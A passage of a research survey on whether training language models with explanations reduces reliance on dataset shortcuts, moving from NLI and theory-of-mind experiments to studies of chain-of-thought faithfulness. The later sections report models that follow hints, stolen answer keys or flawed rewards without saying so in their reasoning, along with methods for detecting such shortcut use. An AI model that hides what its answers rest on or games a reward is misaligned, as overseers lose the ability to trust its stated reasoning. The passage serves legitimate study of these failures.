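| Label-only fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, direct answer | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

Every kind of training raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93% and lowered it on Hi-ToM. On Hi-ToM, the reasoning model scored 1.1 points higher than the label-only model at 7 billion parameters and 1.2 points lower at 3 billion, so reasoning gave no visible protection against the drop.

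The Hi-ToM scores are hard to interpret because that dataset has such a strong shortcut. A high score there wouldn't have shown that a model reasons about beliefs. The low scores are slightly more informative, since neither sound reasoning nor Hi-ToM's own shortcut would produce them. The last-container rule from ExploreToM might produce them, because it fails when someone moves the object after a character has left. But the two datasets also differ in their stories and the form of their questions, and a model trained heavily on one could do worse on the other for that reason alone. Counting how often the trained models' wrong answers match the ExploreToM rules would help decide between these explanations, but Zhong and colleagues don't report such a count.

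The written reasoning deteriorated too. A language model rated it on a scale up to 10, and training on ExploreToM lowered the rating for logical consistency from 4.5 to 1.0. But the rating for sticking to the facts of the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model with a shortcut can reach its answer in a few words, without inventing events. In one example after training on shortcut data, the model works out only what Jack would think, then presents this as what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks.

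This is to be expected when only the answer is rewarded. Zhong and colleagues had also switched off the penalty that often keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, which may have let the reasoning drift further. Fine-tuning on good written reasoning would have pushed the model to keep its own reasoning coherent. They left that comparison out because such reasoning is expensive to collect, so the experiment did not test whether self-rationalisation would have done better on ExploreToM.

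### Training on data without a detected shortcut

The results look quite different for OpenToM, a set of stories, and ToMATO, a set of conversations, both of which passed the audit. Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5 make the smallest edits to test items that would change the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". These edits serve the same purpose as those in CAD. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models.

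| | OpenToM | OpenToM, edited | ToMATO | ToMATO, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Label-only fine-tuning | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, direct answer | 78.7 | – | 87.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

The reasoning model leads the label-only model by 6 points on the original OpenToM questions and by 15 on the edited ones. On ToMATO, the lead grows from 2 points to more than 11. Higher general accuracy alone would not make the lead so much larger on edited items, so the label-only model probably relied more on cues that the edits left in place.

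From the same two accuracies, Zhong and colleagues calculate how many originally correct answers must have stayed correct. If a model gets a share a of the original items right and a share c of the edited ones, this is at least

(a + c − 1) / a

For OpenToM, the share is 59% for the label-only model and 79% for the reasoning model. These are minimums, since the formula assumes the least favourable overlap between the two sets of correct answers.

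The paper attributes most of the reasoning model's remaining errors to edits that made the right answer ambiguous, and reports that the model's drop is smaller without those items. It doesn't report the same correction for the label-only model, whose drop would probably shrink too.

The reasoning model also transferred better between datasets. After training on OpenToM, it scored 70.4% on ToMATO, while the label-only model scored 56.8%, well below the untrained model's 67.5%. ToMATO is a better test of transfer than Hi-ToM because no known shortcut inflates its scores. When Zhong and colleagues moved the OpenToM stories to hospitals, museums and airports, the label-only model's score fell by 7.2 points and the reasoning model's by 0.9.

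Some of this gain may come from differences in training rather than from the reasoning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started 20 times higher for reinforcement learning than for label-only fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is between reinforcement learning with and without reasoning, where reasoning added 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. But the version without reasoning has no scores on edited items, so it's unclear how much of the gain in robustness comes from reasoning.

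The benefit also seems to depend on having the reasoning at test time. Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model the question along with the trained model's reasoning, minus the final answer. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO, about two thirds of the gain from training in both cases. Some of this improvement could be leakage, because the last step of the reasoning may already state the conclusion, but a label-first model couldn't benefit from reasoning in this way.

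Another experiment came closer to training on explanations by giving the model an extra reward point if it correctly named, for every level of the question, whose belief was at issue and what the belief was about. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on OpenToM and 1.9 on ToMATO. An answer-only reward doesn't discourage shortcuts. Rewarding correct intermediate steps could do so to some extent, but Zhong and colleagues didn't try it on ExploreToM, where it would matter most.

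Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning can also be misled by text in the prompt. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models that answer questions about images, all trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. Captions that asserted a wrong answer substantially lowered the models' accuracy, even though the image was enough to answer the question. Warning the models that the caption might be wrong recovered some of the lost accuracy, as did training on a mix of correct and misleading captions. One model scored 1.0 to 5.2 points higher on all five benchmarks when Zhao and colleagues cut its reasoning short. The captions are cues that appear at test time, not correlations learned in training, and the study did not compare these models with one trained on labels alone.

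### What written rationales cost a larger model

The best recent evidence on fine-tuning with written rationales is about accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each of 18 datasets, once with labels alone and once with a rationale before the label. Each training set had 20,000 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

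Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. They raised it by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, and also helped on two sets of science exam questions. The losses were much smaller than the gains in maths. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, a test of whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, but the loss shrank to 4.7 points when Zhu and colleagues searched for better training settings. The loss on a set of product reviews was 0.2 points.

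Harder tasks gained more. In the fitted line, the benefit reaches zero when the label-only model is about 84% accurate. (The published equation has a plus sign where it needs a minus to match the data.) Label-only models in the SNLI experiments often scored near or above that level, so a small loss there would be unsurprising.

Zhu and colleagues also read 100 cases where the model with rationales was wrong and the label-only model was right. In 75 of them the rationale was illogical or missed the point, in 23 it repeated the question, and in 2 the label did not follow from the rationale. For example, the model explained that a news item about a computer company's postponed conference was about the company's decisions, and labelled it "business" instead of "science and technology". We would expect these errors from a rationale-first model if bad rationales cause wrong labels. Because the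 sample includes only cases where the model with rationales failed, we can't tell from it how often good rationales prevented errors.

A control experiment on three datasets replaced the rationales with meaningless placeholders of equal length. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, which rules out the extra length as the cause. The difficulty of learning to write explanations could still be the cause, because a fixed series of placeholders is far easier to learn than thousands of different explanations.

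Rationales did better on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, took the most frequent one, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They grouped these answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

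Rationales lowered calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvements, the average fell from 0.506 to 0.059. Improvements in calibration and accuracy have a correlation of 0.97 across the datasets, although the four maths sets lie so far from most of the others that they probably account for much of it. If a label-only model gives nearly the same answer every time, its confidence is close to 1 and its calibration error is close to its error rate, so making it more accurate also makes it better calibrated.

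Better calibration doesn't imply less reliance on artifacts. If 90% of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, a model that answers "contradiction" with 90% confidence whenever it sees the word is perfectly calibrated on those items, even though it relies entirely on the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues didn't use hard subsets, challenge sets or planted cues, so their results show how rationales can harm a 7-billion-parameter model but not whether they make it any more robust.

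### Explanations in the prompt

Large models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave five models eight labelled examples. The examples came with no explanations, with an explanation of the right label, or with an explanation for every possible label, each written as if that label were correct. With explanations for every label, the model also wrote an argument for each label before choosing one. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations in the examples.

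The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models from the published results. The prompts contained SNLI examples for SNLI and HANS, ANLI examples for ANLI, and QQP examples for QQP and PAWS. The task in PAWS is to judge whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, so word overlap is a bad guide to the answer.

| Test data | Labels only | Right label explained | Every label explained |
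|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | 82.6 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| HANS | 80.7 | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI | 62.2 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| QQP (ordinary) | 80.6 | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| PAWS | 61.3 | 59.9 | 65.0 |

Explaining only the right label helped on HANS and ANLI but lowered accuracy on PAWS in all five models. The PAWS losses are between 0.6 and 2 points, less than the variation between different sets of examples, so the loss in any one model is weak evidence. Explaining every label gave higher scores on all three harder tests and lower scores on both ordinary ones. On PAWS, it raised the scores of four models by 4.6 to 8.3 points and lowered the score of the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, by 6.6.

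A reading of GPT-4o's answers on ANLI suggests how arguing for every label helps. When the model gave only one explanation, it often answered "neutral" because the premise didn't state something that it implied. When it also had to argue for the other labels, it was more likely to identify the implication. The method also led to new errors, for instance when the model used outside knowledge about a film director.

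Explaining only the right label in the examples may not have helped much. On ANLI, GPT-4o scored 75.6%, 63.9% and 65.1% on the dataset's three rounds with these explanations, and about the same (74.9%, 65.5% and 66.0%) with plain examples and an instruction to think step by step. The benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning at test time, not from the content of the explanations. Examples that explained every label did better than either (77.4%, 67.6% and 67.7%), and instructing the model to consider every label didn't produce the same improvement.

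None of this tests whether explanations keep a model from learning a shortcut. Eight examples are too few to convey the weak correlations in SNLI, and any shortcuts the models use presumably come from earlier training. Honda and Oka show that a model can rely less on its first guess when it has to consider alternatives. That is useful for robustness, but Ross and colleagues and Ludan and colleagues measured a different effect.

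### Which cues large models can still use

Large models might have outgrown the old artifacts, in which case there would be less for explanations to correct. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this with eight large language models and several smaller classifiers that they fine-tuned or took from earlier work. They removed words from NLI items and measured how much of a model's performance above chance remained:

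share retained = (accuracy on corrupted items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

For example, OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training data, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI items and 73.3% when all nouns were missing. Both scores are corrected for any general preference for one label. Chance is 33.3%, so the model retained 70% of its above-chance accuracy (40.0 of 57.5 percentage points).

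That is a lot for a task where nouns usually identify who and what the sentences are about. Without nouns, the systems that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on the adversarially written ANLI. Larger models weren't consistently different from smaller ones.

The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been public for years. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences published after 1 September 2026 as premises and had two other language models write new hypotheses, one set in MNLI's style and one without its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues remained. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the items in MNLI's style. Seven models were also tested with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not" and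 "never", and they kept more of their accuracy on the items without the cues. Memorisation can't explain a pattern on new items, so the cues are the likely cause.

Only one of the eight models, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It was also the only one that did not clearly show the contrast between the two benchmarks, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This could mean that reasoning reduces the use of cues, but the evidence is weak. Grok answered only 400 items per task, so its MNLI figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Its scores are also not corrected for label preference, because the service doesn't return the necessary probabilities. This correction is large for some models, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share on MNLI from 22% to 49%. Mistral Large 3, which answers directly and also lacks the correction, retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, so its contrast is not much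 stronger than Grok's.

On the new items, Grok behaved much like the other models. It retained 50% on those in MNLI's style and 42% on the others, but with so few items, this difference could be due to chance. Within the MNLI-style set, it lost 22.7 fewer points when nouns were removed from items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than when they were removed from the rest, a statistically significant difference. A model that reasons first can evidently still use these cues.

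A model can use a cue when half the information is missing without relying on it when the whole item is available. If the nouns are gone and the hypothesis contains "never", guessing "contradiction" is sensible. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact new items without the cues, so they evidently don't need the cues to draw the inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether reasoning models in general rely less on MNLI's artifacts. Results from Grok 4.7 alone can't settle that question, because its reasoning can't be turned off for comparison.

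## Whether the explanation shows what the label rested on

Reading a model's explanations would take much less work than building a challenge set or planting a cue, but it may not show whether the model is robust. Training on human explanations rewards a model for writing what a person would write, whatever its label depended on, so the model can give good reasons that it didn't use to choose the label.

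*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. Training a model on human explanations mainly makes its explanations plausible and doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

### Two models with the same explanation

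Suppose two label-first models receive the premise "A boy is swimming in a pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in the pool". Both answer "contradiction" and explain that if a boy is swimming in the pool, somebody is in it. Model A chose its label by comparing the two sentences, while Model B answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody", then writes an explanation that fits the sentences and the label. We can tell the models apart by rewording the hypothesis without "nobody".

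| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in the pool | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| The pool is empty | contradiction | contradiction | neutral |

Model B processes the premise but doesn't use it to choose the label, like the network in the toy case that names the animal but bases the label on the full stop. A single changed answer is weak evidence, since a model might handle the word "empty" badly. A reliable test needs many such edits, along with similar edits that leave the cue in place.

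*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four requirements. The stated reasons must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The paper is less strict about soundness, because a model can itself reason badly. Model B's explanation is sound but fails the other three requirements.

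### Do the label and the explanation use the same information?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's labels and explanations are connected at all, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. They used label-first T5 models trained on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E.

In one test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If labels and explanations broke down at very different noise levels, the two would have little in common. The researchers rated the explanations by how much they helped another T5 model find the correct answer. On the first version of CoS-E, labels and explanations both held up at a noise variance of 15 and collapsed at about 20. For example, when asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model still answered "have fun" with a valid reason at 15, but produced neither a usable answer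 nor a reason at 20.

The other test estimated how strongly each input word affected the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, and retrained the model. This damaged the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation also lowered label accuracy more than random masking. These results held on all three datasets.

So the models hadn't learned labelling and explaining as two unrelated skills. But model B would probably pass both tests, because enough noise would disrupt everything it writes, and the word "nobody" matters to both its label and its explanation. The tests can show that a word affects both outputs, but not whether the model used it as a reason or as a shortcut. Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

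### Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into the input until a fine-tuned T5 model changed its label, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one item, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model correctly changed its label from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

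For a single model that explains its own predicted label, some insertion changed the label in 64% of e-SNLI items. In almost half of these cases, or 31% of all items, the explanation didn't mention the inserted words. The equivalent share of all items was 49% on CoS-E and 43% on ComVE. Pipelines and models that explained without first committing to a label were not consistently better or worse.

These percentages aren't general rates of unfaithfulness, because they depend on how many insertions the researchers tried and because an insertion can change the label by making the model attend to other words. The test can also miss shortcuts, since an explanation that mentions "nobody" would pass even if the model used the word only as a cue.

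Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by turning them into new inputs. One model labelled a pair of sentences neutral because people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it labelled them "entailment", so its stated reason didn't support its original label. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that this test needs hand-written rules for each dataset.

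*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that when larger models reason before answering, their reasoning can leave out what the answer rested on. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Position here works much like a dataset artifact. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. When a bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

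### How often reasoning models mention a cue

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave each of 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

He used two methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, he searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what a professor believes, and had a panel of three language models judge only the remaining cases.

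| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
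| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The criterion makes a large difference in the professor row, where the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. By Claude's judgment, the overall rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). Young says one likely reason is that his hints were more explicit. Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint, since small changes to a prompt can change an answer, and in those cases there is no influence to acknowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a similar warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

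These figures cover only hints stated in words. Young also tested the hint most like a dataset artifact, which was moving the suggested answer to the first position. This caused only 186 switches, and he left them out of the comparison because neither method suits a cue without text.

Models probably mention a cue less often when it is less explicit. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. Either a summary stated the preference directly, or the model had to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. When they had to infer the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer. The models could mostly infer the preference, since all 11 that took a separate test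 identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

A model might acknowledge every cue and still rely on cues as much as before. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, adjusted the internal activations of three models to make them acknowledge cues more often. The models did so, but they still used the cues about as often as before. This makes shortcuts easier to notice but doesn't make the model more robust.

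### Detecting shortcuts from early commitment

Another approach ignores what the reasoning says and measures how early the model settles on its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, assume that a model working out an answer becomes confident gradually, while a model using a shortcut is confident almost from the start. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the model's reasoning into steps.
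2. After each step, cut off the rest and insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer.
3. Take the probability p of every possible next token, and compute the confidence as the sum of p · ln p.
4. Plot confidence against progress through the reasoning and compute the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response as a shortcut if the area exceeds a threshold.

Confidence is zero when the model is certain of the next token and negative otherwise. If ten digits are equally likely, confidence is −2.30. If one digit has a probability of 97% and the other nine share the rest equally, it is −0.20. The method needs access to these probabilities but not to the correct answer.

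Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on difficult maths problems and on questions about computer code. They created shortcuts in three ways. An explicit hint attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. An implicit hint gave the answer without comment, for example as the number of a maths problem, and the models learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning. The third shortcut was a flawed reward, which in maths counted any multiple of 5 as correct. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or flawed reward but failed without it.

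The table gives the range over the three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. F1 combines missed shortcuts and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best score. The last column is for GPT-4o, which judged the written responses.

| Task and shortcut | AUROC, early commitment | F1, early commitment | F1, GPT-4o |
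|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Maths, implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Maths, flawed reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Code, flawed reward | 0.70–0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues don't report detection and false-alarm rates separately, and these can't be calculated from F1 alone. If half of the responses were shortcuts, an F1 of 0.89 could mean that the method caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 18% of the faithful responses, or that it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 6%. Flagging every response would then score 0.67. By that standard, early commitment works well for maths with implicit hints or a flawed reward but is nearly useless for code with explicit hints. GPT-4o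 did no better on any task than flagging everything would. Its instructions contained only the response, not the question or hint, so it was in roughly the same position as someone who reads only the explanations.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method, TRACE, which also cuts the reasoning short but samples several answers at each cutoff and checks how often they would earn the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on maths with implicit hints, TRACE had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models but took more than ten times as long.

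This approach is hard to apply to dataset artifacts, mainly because a model can also commit to an answer early when the question is easy. An older test treats reasoning as an afterthought if cutting it short doesn't change the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that, by that test, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The fall may only mean that larger models need the reasoning less. Zhang and colleagues used difficult maths problems, but a good model might recognise many SNLI contradictions immediately without using a shortcut.

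Wang and colleagues set their threshold from the model's average score before reinforcement learning, which assumes that the model wasn't already using shortcuts. That assumption is doubtful when the shortcuts are artifacts in a dataset that has been public for years. Zhang and colleagues found shortcuts harder to detect when a model was only beginning to rely on them, so weak natural cues may be harder to detect than their planted hints. The method can't be used on label-first models.

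### What a reader can infer

A missing acknowledgment is better evidence that a model didn't use a cue when the model usually acknowledges the cues it uses. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a cue, and the model never mentions the cue in the other half. If it acknowledges the cue in 69.7% of the answers that depend on it, as in Young's overall result, an answer without an acknowledgment still has a 23% chance of depending on the cue. If the rate is 35.5%, the chance is 39%. If the model never acknowledges the cue, the chance stays at 50%, so a missing acknowledgment is uninformative.

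Self-rationalising models are probably close to that last case. People don't explain a contradiction label by pointing out that hypotheses with "nobody" are usually contradictions, so a model trained on human explanations has no examples of that kind of explanation to imitate. A good explanation from such a model is therefore almost no evidence that it avoided the artifact.

Bad explanations are somewhat more informative than good ones. If an explanation contradicts the label, only restates it, or would lead the model to a different label, the stated reason probably didn't decide the answer. But this doesn't show that an artifact did, since the model may just be bad at writing explanations. An explanation that openly attributes the answer to a hint is better evidence that the model relied on that hint, though this works only for cues the model can put into words.

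Plausibility may still indicate how faithful a model's explanations are overall. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several models on e-SNLI and ComVE and found that those with more plausible explanations also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness based on internal activations. The paper urges caution because the sample was small, and a correlation across models doesn't show which of a model's explanations to trust. A reader would still have to change the word "nobody" and rerun the model to find out whether a particular label depended on it.
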